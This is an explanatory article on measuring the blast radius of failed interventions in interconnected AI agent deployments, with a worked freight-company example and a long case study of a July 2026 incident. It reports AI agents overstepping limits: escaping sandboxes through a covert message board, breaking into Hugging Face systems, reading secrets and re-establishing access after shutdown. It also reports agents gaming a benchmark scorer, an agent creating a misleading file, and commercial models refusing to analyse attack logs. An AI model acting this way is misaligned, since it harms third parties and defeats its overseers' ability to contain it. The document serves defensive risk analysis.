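# Measuring the blast radius of a failed intervention on an interconnected AI deployment

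## What is measured when an intervention fails

The blast radius of a failure in an AI system is the systems, records, people and money that the failure can harm, directly or through connections. The term matters most when someone has noticed a fault and tried and failed to stop it. From then on, the damage depends more on what the faulty system is connected to than on what first went wrong. Methods for estimating that damage in advance come partly from cloud engineers, who design services so that one fault affects few customers, and partly from economists and epidemiologists, who model how problems spread.

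An agent here is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps. A tool is any software the model can call on to send a message, run code or change a record. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as working in a loop of planning a step, acting, observing the outcome and repeating. Most tools require credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to another system that the agent may use it. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, distinguishes two cases in its guidance *Agent identity and permission management*. In the first, a person has asked for something, and that person's permissions should limit what the agent does. In the second, a schedule, an alarm or another agent has started it with nobody watching.

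Many of the agents rely on the same services, such as databases, file stores and software package repositories. They usually also share a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which developers build many different agents. An organisation's deployment consists of all the agents it runs, along with their tools, data, credentials and services.

A link is any path by which harm can pass from one agent or system to another, such as a shared credential, a message, a common file or a dependence on another's output. Companies can easily have more links than they think. When Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026, they found that few had connected agents to one another on purpose (the main exception was coding tools that launch helper agents). But agents working for different employees were still linked through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Testing each agent separately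 reveals little about such a network, because agents that are safe individually can still form an unsafe collection, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues had already pointed out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025).

### Two sources of method

Cloud engineers use "blast radius" to mean the extent of an incident's impact. This definition comes from a press report on a 2020 talk by Peter DeSantis of Amazon, quoted in the blog post *Blast Radius* (2021). DeSantis gave the example of backup power. Amazon's data centres had relied on battery systems so large that each needed its own room, and a fault in that room put everything it powered at risk. Amazon instead designed a small unit for every server rack, so a failed battery now puts only one rack at risk. The same thinking applies to software. Writing for Google Cloud, Anand and Lunney (2025) note in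 *Avoid global outages by partitioning cloud applications to reduce blast radius* that every change to an application, even a new configuration file, can introduce a bug and cause an outage.

AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) gives the simplest calculation of blast radius. If ten isolated copies of a service, called cells, share 100 requests between them, a failure in one cell leaves 90 per cent of the requests unaffected. This calculation works only because the cells share no data. Shared credentials can break that assumption even when the servers stay separate. Engineers at Google point out that when several jobs run under one service account, an attacker who takes over one job can read whatever the others can read, and has in effect taken over all of them.

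The cell arithmetic leaves out failures that spread, but economists have studied them in banking. When a bank defaults, the banks that lent to it lose money, and any without enough capital to absorb the loss may default in turn. Economists call this financial contagion. They also study what happens when many banks hold the same asset and a fall in its price hurts them all at once, even if none of them has lent to another.

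Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve authors writing in their own names, carry the banking method over to AI in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. A bank estimates the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the money it would then lose, and the amount outstanding at that moment. Their counterpart for an agent is:

*expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius*

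Blast radius takes the place of the amount outstanding. It counts the records, accounts, systems or dollars within the scope of an action. Nagaraj and Lee also call this "reach", but it helps to distinguish the two. An agent's reach is everything it could affect by following existing links, however unlikely. When a fault starts in one agent and travels along links, the blast radius can't exceed that agent's reach, and in ordinary operation it may be much smaller. It is unsafe to rely on that difference because, as Nagaraj and Lee argue, an attack activates permissions that the agent holds but never uses.

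Capital is the part of banking that does not carry over to AI deployments. A bank holds capital to cover financial losses, but no reserve can make a leaked dataset private again or recall an irrevocable payment. Such harm is irreversible, which changes what an intervention can achieve.

### What an operator can do, and how it goes wrong

An intervention is an act meant to stop or correct an agent. Operators have five main kinds, and each leaves something in place even when it works as intended.

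| Intervention | What the operator does | What it leaves in place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | Halts the agent's loop | Its credentials, the messages it has sent, any agents it has launched |
| Revoke credentials | Cancels its keys and tokens | The running program, and any channel that needs no key |
| Isolate | Cuts its network traffic and freezes its queues of pending work | Changes it has already made |
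| Roll back | Restores records to an earlier state | Copies that other systems took in the meantime, and anything sent outside |
| Withdraw the model | Takes the foundation model out of service for every agent built on it | Scripts and scheduled jobs that the agents wrote |

In practice, operators combine them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends that when an agent may be compromised, operators revoke its credentials, block its outgoing traffic, freeze its queues and take a snapshot of the environment where it ran code as evidence for investigators.

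All of this assumes that someone is in a position to act. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts, lists what that person needs: the power to change what happens, enough information to understand it, the authority to decide and a procedure to follow. Agents make each of these harder to provide. The supervisor may see only the final output when the problem began several tool calls earlier, and another company may hold the logs.

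An intervention fails if it lets harm continue or does serious harm itself. The plainest case is an intervention that comes too late. Jenkins and colleagues note that an agent may act faster than a person can review, and Nagaraj and Lee likewise note that a kill switch helps only if detection comes before the damage. When the harm is reversible, a late intervention means lost time and repair work. A stop that arrives one second after an irreversible payment cannot recover it, though it may still prevent the next one.

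An intervention can also happen on time and still be incomplete. Reid and colleagues describe an operator shutting down a supervising agent while the agents it launched carry on, unseen and with nobody in charge. Revoking an agent's access may leave its registration and its trust relationships with other systems in place, which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls a dormant but persistent threat. The remedy is removing the identity altogether. Rollbacks are also partial more often than they appear to be. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that modify themselves, counts a rollback as complete only if cached data, inherited components and downstream agents each pass their own tests afterwards.

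Links to other organisations make completeness harder still, because a company cannot reverse its agent's commitment to a partner on its own. The partner has to agree, or a contract or court has to settle the matter, and this happens at human speed. The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents also involved a second company, Hugging Face. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a partial legal remedy in which revoking one authority would cancel every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents, and counterparties would refuse to deal with an agent whose credential they know is invalid. The agent's cooperation would then matter much less. The proposal still depends on the counterparty learning of the revocation or the credential expiring, so some of the lateness problem would remain.

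Sometimes the operator stops the wrong thing. Reid and colleagues give three reasons why people misidentify the cause of a failure among many agents: the record has gaps, the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to find, or there was no decisive step and the harm arose from many individually reasonable actions. In the last case, no single agent would be the right one to stop.

In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people while taking part in the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI models from several companies work in a shared digital environment. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, went looking for the list and created an empty file with a plausible name. Every agent that found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list. The error persisted because people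 had corrected the agents but not the file or the agents' stored memories.

Other interventions work at first but are later reversed. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response to an AI system outside human control into containment, which arrests the incident, and neutralisation, which removes the threat. Relaxing containment before neutralisation restores the earlier conditions. Gruetzemacher is writing about catastrophes that call for shutting down networks and power supplies, but the same logic applies to a single office agent. If a scheduler restarts a paused agent overnight with the same memory and the same poisoned file in its folder, the pause has stopped the incident for only a few hours.

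Finally, the intervention itself can cause damage. Google's engineers warn that a programming error can make an automated response do something nobody foresaw, and that a badly designed response can cut off the services staff need for the repair. They would require a person's approval before automation makes a large change to one server or any change across all of them. Locking a system down whenever there is uncertainty makes it more secure but less reliable than letting it keep serving, so some harm from caution is unavoidable. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests narrowing an agent's permissions instead of revoking them all where stopping it outright would cause significant loss.

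### A freight company with 120 agents

As an example, an invented freight company runs 120 agents, all on one foundation model. The agents quote prices, book lorries, update delivery addresses, send invoices and answer customers. Each agent has technical links, such as shared files, credentials and direct calls, to 4 other agents on average, and can send text to 8 others. All 120 install software from one package repository and use one customer database. Some also deal with two outside partners, a haulage carrier and a customs broker.

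These numbers are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic and don't come from a real firm. The business is realistic, though. Reid and colleagues mention agents from the supplier HappyRobot that negotiate rates with carriers and handle bookings for freight operators including DHL and Ryder. For now, the carriers they deal with are mostly human. The invented company is more densely connected than most of the firms Reid and colleagues consulted.

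### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Suppose that at 09:00 the company's address agent and two agents to which it has delegated work start writing wrong delivery addresses into the database, each corrupting 20 records an hour. At 10:00 the operator revokes the address agent's credential, which stops it. The two helpers have their own credentials and continue until 14:00. Five booking agents that were working correctly shared the revoked credential, so they sit idle for two hours until someone issues a new one. Each would have handled 30 bookings an hour.

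The fault's total harm is 220 wrong addresses, 60 in the first hour and 160 in the next four. This is the figure customers and insurers care about.

The extra harm due to the failed intervention is smaller. It is a difference:

*extra harm = harm with the failed intervention − harm had the intervention worked*

If the revocation had stopped all three agents at 10:00, there would have been 60 wrong addresses, so the failure accounts for the other 160. Better handling of helpers could have avoided those 160, but only earlier detection or prevention would have reduced the first 60.

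The intervention also harms healthy work, here by delaying 300 bookings. This harm should count in the decision whether to revoke the credential, but not in the difference above, because a completely successful revocation would have delayed the same 300. It can also extend beyond the faulty agent's reach. For example, withdrawing the foundation model would stop agents to which the address agent had no path. When an intervention is harmful in itself, the harm to healthy work may be the only large number of the three, with an extra harm of zero.

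Nobody observes the harm that would have occurred had the intervention worked, so someone has to model it, and the estimate depends on the standard chosen for a working intervention. If the company's plan had promised a stop within ten minutes of the first wrong address, the baseline would fall from 60 records to 10 and the extra harm would rise to 210. Each estimate is correct for its own standard. An operator who wants to compare one year's estimate with the next has to write the standard down and keep to it.

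### What an estimate has to fix in advance

The question "What is the blast radius of our deployment?" can't be answered until it specifies the starting agent, the assumed failure, the types of harm and the time horizon. A usable version is, "If the address agent begins writing wrong records, and a revocation one hour later misses the two agents that the address agent has delegated to, how many records will be wrong and how many parcels will have gone astray by the end of the day?"

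The starting agent matters because agents differ widely in what they can read or change. An average over all 120 agents would combine results for agents that only read tracking numbers with results for agents that can change bank details.

Assuming that the intervention has failed also matters because bad conditions tend to occur together. An attack that makes an agent misbehave may also extend the agent's permissions and suppress the logs that would reveal the attack. Nagaraj and Lee simulated this for a fleet of customer-service agents, with illustrative parameters. When they averaged the factors in their formula separately and multiplied the averages, the expected financial loss per session was $838. When they let the factors vary together, it was $1,775. An operator who combines the blast radius from an ordinary day with a failed stop will therefore underestimate the damage, because the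 stop is more likely to fail when the blast radius is large.

Nagaraj and Lee record each type of harm in a separate column (money, exposed data and breaches of rules, in their running example) and argue that no defensible exchange rate converts one into another. Many managers will still want a single figure. They can have one, but whoever sets the rate between a leaked customer record and a delayed parcel is making a value judgement and should sign it. Irreversible harm needs its own column either way, because no intervention after the event reduces it.

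The time horizon enters even before anything has spread. If each consequential action carries the same small chance *h* of being harmful, independently of the others, then over *T* actions without review the chance of at least one harmful action is

*1 − (1 − h)^T*

With *h* at one in a thousand, the chance is about 10 per cent over 100 actions and 63 per cent over 1,000. Doubling the number of actions always somewhat less than doubles the chance, so Nagaraj and Lee, whose formula this is, are wrong to describe the growth as faster than proportional. An agent may take 1,000 actions in an afternoon, so an estimate "per incident" can mean almost anything unless it states the period it covers.

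### Three ways for harm to spread

How far the harm then travels depends on how it travels, and here the borrowed methods part company.

Some harm spreads by copying itself. A malicious instruction hidden in a message can lead the agent that reads it to send the same instruction on, and the sender loses nothing by doing so. False information spreads similarly, as o3's contact list did. Checks by later agents may not help much. Reid and colleagues cite a test by A. Barrak of a chain with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them. This kind of spread can be described with two measures from epidemiology. The transmission probability is the chance that harm at one end of a link passes to the other, and the branching ratio is the average number of further agents that one affected agent affects. If the branching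 ratio is above one, a large outbreak is possible. In the freight company, such harm can move through both the technical links and the text channels. Nagaraj and Lee find that dividing the technical network no longer limits the size of an outbreak if persuasion by text can sustain one without that network.

Other harm spreads as a shortfall. When the booking agents stop, the agents that dispatch lorries receive no bookings and the carrier's lorries wait, even though nothing has infected the dispatch agents. Whether the dispatch agents fail in turn depends on their buffer, which is anything that lets a system absorb a failure without passing it on, such as a backlog of earlier bookings or a person who can take orders by phone. Shortfalls follow the same mathematics as banks that owe one another money, which tracks amounts, whereas the epidemic model counts cases. The amount matters because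 a dispatch agent that misses 5 per cent of its bookings is in a different position from one that misses all of them. Pausing an agent stops it from copying harm to others, but immediately starts a shortfall for everyone who was waiting on its work.

The remaining kind needs no path between agents. If the supplier of the foundation model ships a faulty update, all 120 agents may go wrong at the same time, including pairs that have never exchanged data. The model is a common exposure, something many agents share whose failure affects them all at once. The package repository and the customer database are also common exposures. Reid and colleagues' 2025 report lists "monoculture collapse", in which similar models fail on the same inputs, separately from errors that cascade from one agent to the next. Measuring this risk requires estimating how likely agents are to fail together, which neither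 a count of links nor an average number of failures shows. If each of the 120 agents has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given month, the expected number of failures is 1.2 whether they fail independently or all together, but the company faces a 1 per cent chance of losing every agent only if they fail together.

A single incident can spread in all three ways. Someone plants a malicious package in the repository, and 30 of the company's agents install it overnight. Those 30 send messages that mislead another 10. In the morning the operator pauses all 40, and agents that had neither installed the package nor been misled run out of work. Estimating the effect of this incident means running the calculations in that order, because each one starts from the result of the one before. An agent that both installed the package and read a misleading message should count only once.

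## A documented case: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Six days earlier, OpenAI had intervened to stop similar activity by its agents, then restarted the tests. Both companies later published accounts detailed enough to trace each attempt to stop the agents and count what the agents reached afterwards.

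The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a secret string as proof. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it adds to its public products. Each agent had its own isolated computing environment, with no direct internet access and no approved way to contact the others. It could still install software from a package service, OpenAI's self-hosted copy of Artifactory. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that many research workloads shared one credential for this service by design.

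METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Many of the agents probably had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Some agents had budgets large enough to keep trying for days.

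### The interventions in order

Agents had been leaving one another messages on the package service since 12 May, when one asked whether any other agent had a copy of a missing file. This required only the shared credential OpenAI had given them, not a software flaw. Later that month, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the improvised message board, and also noticed some forbidden internet access. The activity continued through June.

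On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the package service. The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to network scanning inside its research environment. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and a way into the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Heavy agent activity continued for another week and knocked the service out late on 4 July. The outage drew a much stronger response than the scanning had. On 5 July responders found an administrator-level compromise, took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They also removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the flawed parts of the software. A clean copy of the service came online at 01:16 on 6 July (all times here are UTC). It held none of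 the agents' messages, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes this as a side effect of the rebuild rather than a deliberate attempt to close the board.

Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the public internet again, less than 47 hours after the clean copy had come online. Agents were idle for much of that time; the earliest transcripts METR obtained begin at around 21:00 on 7 July. By the afternoon of 8 July, the agents had a new message board. Revoking their credentials did not stop them from using it, because they could write to it without logging in.

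Over the next few days, agents got past the rest of their isolation by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. On 11 July, agents started running their own code on Hugging Face's production systems. In under 13 hours, they went from one worker, a server process that handles datasets, to administrator-level access in several clusters of machines.

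At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, in what resembled an intervention. By early that morning, all eleven of the agents that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect that some outside process killed the runs. Probably nobody did this to stop the attack, since OpenAI did not yet know about it. Activity on the board dropped sharply, but the remaining agents still downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories about 23 hours later. Credentials that agents had posted to the board also remained available to others. The case suggests that removing the leaders of a group of agents may not contain the rest.

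Hugging Face, not OpenAI, ended the intrusion. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, the intruder had rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path. On 13 July, Hugging Face contacted Modal, a cloud provider, because the agents were working from a computing environment rented by one of Modal's customers. By 16 July, Hugging Face had fixed the flaws the agents had used to enter, removed their footholds, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), commercial AI models refused to analyse the logs because they contained real attack commands, so the responders switched to a model they could run on their own machines. Few response plans would include this obstacle.

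Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring raised a new alert at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords, from OpenAI's cloud systems and created another administrator account. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace some credentials that had turned up in the investigation. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, which is how OpenAI found out that it was responsible, as Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

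The containment that followed was much broader. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that had carried the agents' messages. They blocked ExploitGym completely, cut off outbound network access for research workloads and removed the package service from that environment. On 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the research model's family. Two days later OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. Although the whole company was working on the response, the 23 July shutdown had missed a lightly used version from the research model's family, which OpenAI shut down six days later, on 29 July.

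### What the agents reached

The counts below come from three organisations that looked at different evidence, and no single number covers the incident. The last two rows draw on Hugging Face's forensic timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

| What was counted | Number | Who counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents that used the message board | about 1,200 | METR |
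| Messages and files they posted | over 70,000 | METR |
| Agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face | about 700 | METR |
| Hugging Face production workers that ran the agents' code | 41 | OpenAI |
| Private code repositories that agents downloaded | 4 | OpenAI |
| Accounts that agents used on other companies' services | 4 | OpenAI |
| Attack actions that investigators recovered | about 17,600 | Hugging Face |
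| Customer datasets that agents opened | 5 | Hugging Face |

Several of these figures depend heavily on the unit counted. The part of the package service that held the board contained about 20 million files and directories. About 1.2 million had names beginning with the prefix that agents used for messages, and most of those were fragments of larger files. Reassembled, these entries come to roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, plus a few thousand items investigators could not classify. A company that counted raw entries would overstate the traffic between its agents many times over.

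Whether an agent joined the attack depended far more on whether it had found the board than on whether it was part of the test. The 700 attackers were a small fraction of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. But among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in, though some perhaps only briefly.

The agents also accessed accounts at companies that had no part in the evaluation. In updates to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts, each on a different service. The agents used one as a relay and staging point and another to store data, and they only read from the other two. OpenAI found no wider damage to those providers, and Modal confirmed its platform was not compromised. The count covers only this incident, as OpenAI also mentions "a few accounts" that agents accessed during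 other evaluations.

OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or on how its products worked. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its site, and it verified that the software it distributes was clean. In a later timeline, Hugging Face adds that the five datasets were the only customer content the agents accessed, and that the only customer records they read were technical data about search queries. The datasets' names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or a similar benchmark.

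The damage in this case, five datasets, is not a good guide to the typical damage from a breach of this kind. By 12 July the agents held credentials for Hugging Face's databases, code, cloud accounts and internal messaging, but they did little with most of them because their goal was narrow. Hugging Face believes they were after the test's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already worked out how to produce the secret strings, which alone would have earned full marks in OpenAI's version of the test. On either account, the agents' goal kept the blast radius far smaller than their access allowed, and agents with the same access and a different goal could have done much more.

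The extra harm from the failed intervention is unusually easy to work out. If the response of 5 July had held, agents would not have entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, so everything in the lower half of the table counts as extra harm. If the comparison is instead with a stop on 27 June, the outage of 4 July also counts. Harm to healthy work mostly came later, when OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August.

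The outside investigation supports some parts of this account better than others. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly every transcript they read dates from 7 July or later. The investigation's terms excluded the agents' earlier behaviour in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. Because there were about 1,300 very long transcripts, the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

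The counts of agents and messages are still fairly reliable. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages to their senders and concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant traffic. But nobody outside OpenAI has checked its account of what its staff knew and decided on 27 June and 5 July, and that account matters most for explaining the failure.

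### Why the early interventions failed

A research team saw signs of the message board in late May, and responders correctly identified it on 27 June. But different people led the response on 5 and 6 July, and OpenAI says that neither the board's existence nor the importance of the agents' communication was apparent to them. They were dealing with a broken service and a security hole, for which patching the hole, revoking credentials, rebuilding and restarting was a reasonable plan. It did nothing about the many agents that had impossible tasks and a habit of looking for help. OpenAI was slow to change its view of the problem. It writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it has kept updating, that it at first understood even the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security issue.

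It is still unknown why the staff on call let the June run continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report gives none of its employees' reasoning, and that omission is serious here. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces a *New York Times* report that two employees had told executives months earlier that nobody was properly monitoring the models during testing. According to the newspaper, executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time. This suggests pressure to keep tests running, but it doesn't show that the pressure affected the decision of 27 June.

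For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also says that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be right, but the pausing rule looks like the more important change, because the 27 June alert also reached responders and they let the run continue.

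Training is also part of the explanation. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first board and the unintended internet access existed. It later reviewed the training records and found rare cases in which agents used improvised channels to work together, behaviour that training had reinforced. Wiping the board on 6 July deleted the messages but did not change the model. However, the agents may not have needed this training to start another board. The agent that founded the main board on 8 July appears to have noticed first that it could create directories on the service, then that other agents were using the same service, and then that directory names could carry a request for help. If a capable agent can work that out in a few hours, retraining the model would not have been enough to prevent another board either, as long as agents could write to something that other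 agents read.

The events of 19 July show the same weakness in another form. Agents running a different internal model, in unrelated runs, found material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package service and used it to regain administrator access. If OpenAI had withdrawn the research model on 13 July and done nothing else, that material would still have been there for the next model to find.

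### What a map drawn on 1 July would have shown

Suppose that on 1 July, between the ignored alert and the outage, someone at OpenAI had mapped every connection its test agents were permitted to use. The package service would have been in the middle, connected to nearly every agent, so any two of those agents would have been two steps apart. The map would also have shown a connection from the service to the internet, because it had permission to fetch packages from there.

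The map would have shown a channel connecting all the agents if each line was labelled with what the service let an agent do, including writing things that other agents could read. With labels that gave only the service's purpose, such as "installs packages", it would have shown thousands of separate agents using a common tool, and nobody would have worried. The first board required only the permissions OpenAI had granted, and the July board required only the minimum needed to install software. Anyone who asked what the service allowed, as well as what it was for, could therefore have seen in advance that isolated agents could become a group of 1,200.

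The map would also have been five days out of date, because agents had held administrator control since 26 June and the permitted connections no longer described what they could do. It might have omitted Hugging Face. A map based on traffic logs would have been more likely to include it, because in May some agents with permitted web access had used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face's site. The 14 credentials that gave agents access in July belonged to strangers and became links only when an agent found them. A map of connections would also have left out what the model had learned in training and any files that a later model could read.

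Once the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, how far they could reach depended on how Hugging Face had connected its own machines, which OpenAI had no way of knowing. A good map on 1 July could have justified keeping the tests switched off on 7 July until agents could no longer write to a service they all shared, but it could not have produced an estimate of 41 workers and four repositories.

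## Mapping what one agent can reach

A map like the one imagined for 1 July starts as a list of every agent, tool, credential, data store and service in the deployment, and every outside party that any of them deals with. The list also includes people who can give an agent instructions and helpers that an agent launches. Each helper is listed with all of its parent's permissions unless the delegation narrows them, as *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes. Banks already keep inventories of their models, and Nagaraj and Lee suggest an equivalent register that ranks agents by autonomy, reversibility and blast radius. Working out the blast radius requires first mapping the links between the items on the list.

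A link points in the direction that harm would travel, which is often not the direction of the request. An agent that looks up a record sends a query to the database, but a false record travels from the database to the agent, so the link should point to the agent. An engineering diagram of which program calls which will have many of these links backwards.

There are four types of link from A to B, where A and B can be agents, stores, services or people:

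- Permission: A can act on B, for example by writing to it or deleting from it. If leaks count as harm, being able to read B is enough.
- Data: B reads something that A wrote or holds.
- Message: A can send B text that B may treat as an instruction.
- Service: B stops working if A stops.

The four types of link need separate labels because different failures spread along different links. The damage from pausing an agent spreads first along its service links, whereas all four types matter if an attacker takes over the agent.

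A path can also combine links of different types. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a coding assistant that serves a whole company and works under the company's credentials. A developer with no access to a repository can ask the assistant to fetch code from it. On the map, this is a message link from the developer to the assistant and a permission link from the assistant to the repository, neither of which would appear in the developer's own list of permissions.

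Two tools that are harmless separately can form an attack path once one agent has both. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) gives an example with two skills, which are add-ons that equip an agent for a particular job. One skill read the user's inbox and the other sent emails. The user asked the agent to check the inbox and "handle what's needed", and a phishing email there got the agent to send data to the attacker. Without the sending skill, the same request and email did no harm. The map therefore has to show what each agent can do with all its tools combined. An agent's powers also tend to grow over time. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to agents' tools, lists a common fault in which tools gain permissions with new features and keep them when the features are dropped.

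### Six nodes from the freight company

All 120 agents in the freight company use the customer database. If the map showed the database as a single node, every agent that writes to it would have a path to every agent that reads from it. But suppose the database's permissions separate its tables, the address agent can write only to the address table, and the booking and dispatch agents never read that table. The address table can then be its own node.

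Here are the links among six nodes, assuming at first that each agent has its own credential:

| From | To | Type | How harm could pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Address agent | Address table | Permission | The agent can write wrong addresses |
| Address table | Invoice agent | Data | The agent reads billing addresses |
| Booking agent | Carrier's booking system | Permission | The agent can book and cancel lorries |
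| Booking agent | Dispatch agent | Message | The booking agent tells it which lorry to load |
| Booking agent | Dispatch agent | Service | Without bookings there is nothing to dispatch |
| Carrier's booking system | Dispatch agent | Data | The agent reads arrival times |

An agent's reach is the set of nodes found by marking everything one link away from it, then everything one link away from those nodes, and so on until a round adds nothing new. For the address agent, the first round adds the address table, the second adds the invoice agent, and the third adds nothing, so the agent reaches two of the other five nodes.

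Suppose the address agent and the booking agent share a credential, as they did in the earlier example. The credential opens both the address table and the carrier's booking system, so each agent gains a permission link to whatever the other could already act on. Each also gains a service link to the other, because misuse by one may lead someone to cancel the credential that both need. If we start again from the address agent, the first round adds the address table, the carrier's system and the booking agent, and the second adds the invoice agent and the dispatch agent. The address agent's reach is now all five nodes, and the booking agent's has also risen from two to five. Neither agent has a new tool, and a diagram of which agents talk to each other would look the same.

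If the map is complete, a fault in the address agent can affect at most five nodes, though it may affect fewer. *X-AgentRed* (2026) builds a similar graph of tools, which links one tool to another when the first tool's effect can meet a condition the second needs to run. The second tool may still not run, because its other conditions may not hold. In the freight company, the invoice agent might compare each billing address with last month's and reject the changes. Reach also doesn't measure how much harm arrives at each node.

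Missing a link is a more serious error than including one that could never carry harm. The extra link makes the estimated reach too large, which leads to some unnecessary caution, but a missing link leaves out nodes that harm could reach. In this example, overlooking one shared credential would have hidden three of the five nodes.

Some methods list whole routes instead. For applications built from several agents, *ATAG* (2025) finds every path from an entry point to an attacker's final goal and ranks the paths by risk. This gives more detail, but the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the map. Finding only what an agent can reach requires checking each link just once, so it remains practical for very large maps.

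### How small permissions add up

Each of the freight company's agents has technical links to four others on average. If those links never overlapped, an agent would reach 4 others in one step, 16 more in two and 64 more in three, or 84 of the other 119. Real links overlap, so we can't tell from this arithmetic how far ordinary permissions chain together in practice. The best evidence on that comes from office computer networks.

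In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) studied what they called identity snowball attacks. When someone logs in to a computer, the computer keeps a credential that lets it act for that person. An attacker who controls the computer can use the credential on every machine where that person is an administrator, collect the credentials of anyone logged in there, and use those to reach more machines.

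They mapped one large organisation using 8.5 days of records from March 2007. The nodes were machines, accounts and security groups. The links ran from a machine to the accounts logged in on it, from an account to its groups, and from accounts and groups to the machines they administered. The map had 197,631 machines and about 4.5 million links. They then picked 1,000 machines at random from those in use during the period. From 981 of them, an attacker could have reached more than 1,000 other machines. Most accounts had administrator rights on only a few machines, but a small number of very large groups and widely used accounts connected the rest.

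The map treats every login as permanent, but people log out and their credentials expire. Dunagan and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with the opposite assumption, that each login happened only once and its credential vanished immediately. From the median starting machine, an attacker would still have reached over 700 machines within a day and over 1,000 within four days, so the large reach was not just a result of assuming permanent logins.

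Heat-ray was a program that proposed links to remove. In ten rounds, which took less than three hours, the researchers accepted 1,745 changes that they judged would not stop people doing their jobs. After that, only 41 of 1,000 starting machines could reach more than 1,000 others. Simpler rules, based only on the number of links each group or account had, still left more than 240 starting machines with that reach. The value of removing a link depends on what can be reached through it, which a rule based on one node at a time doesn't take into account.

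These results are calculations on one organisation's map, and in 2009 the researchers knew of no such attack inside a large company's network. According to *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, both attackers and administrators now use software that draws these maps, and a prominent example, BloodHound, models the identity snowball.

### Permissions that nobody uses

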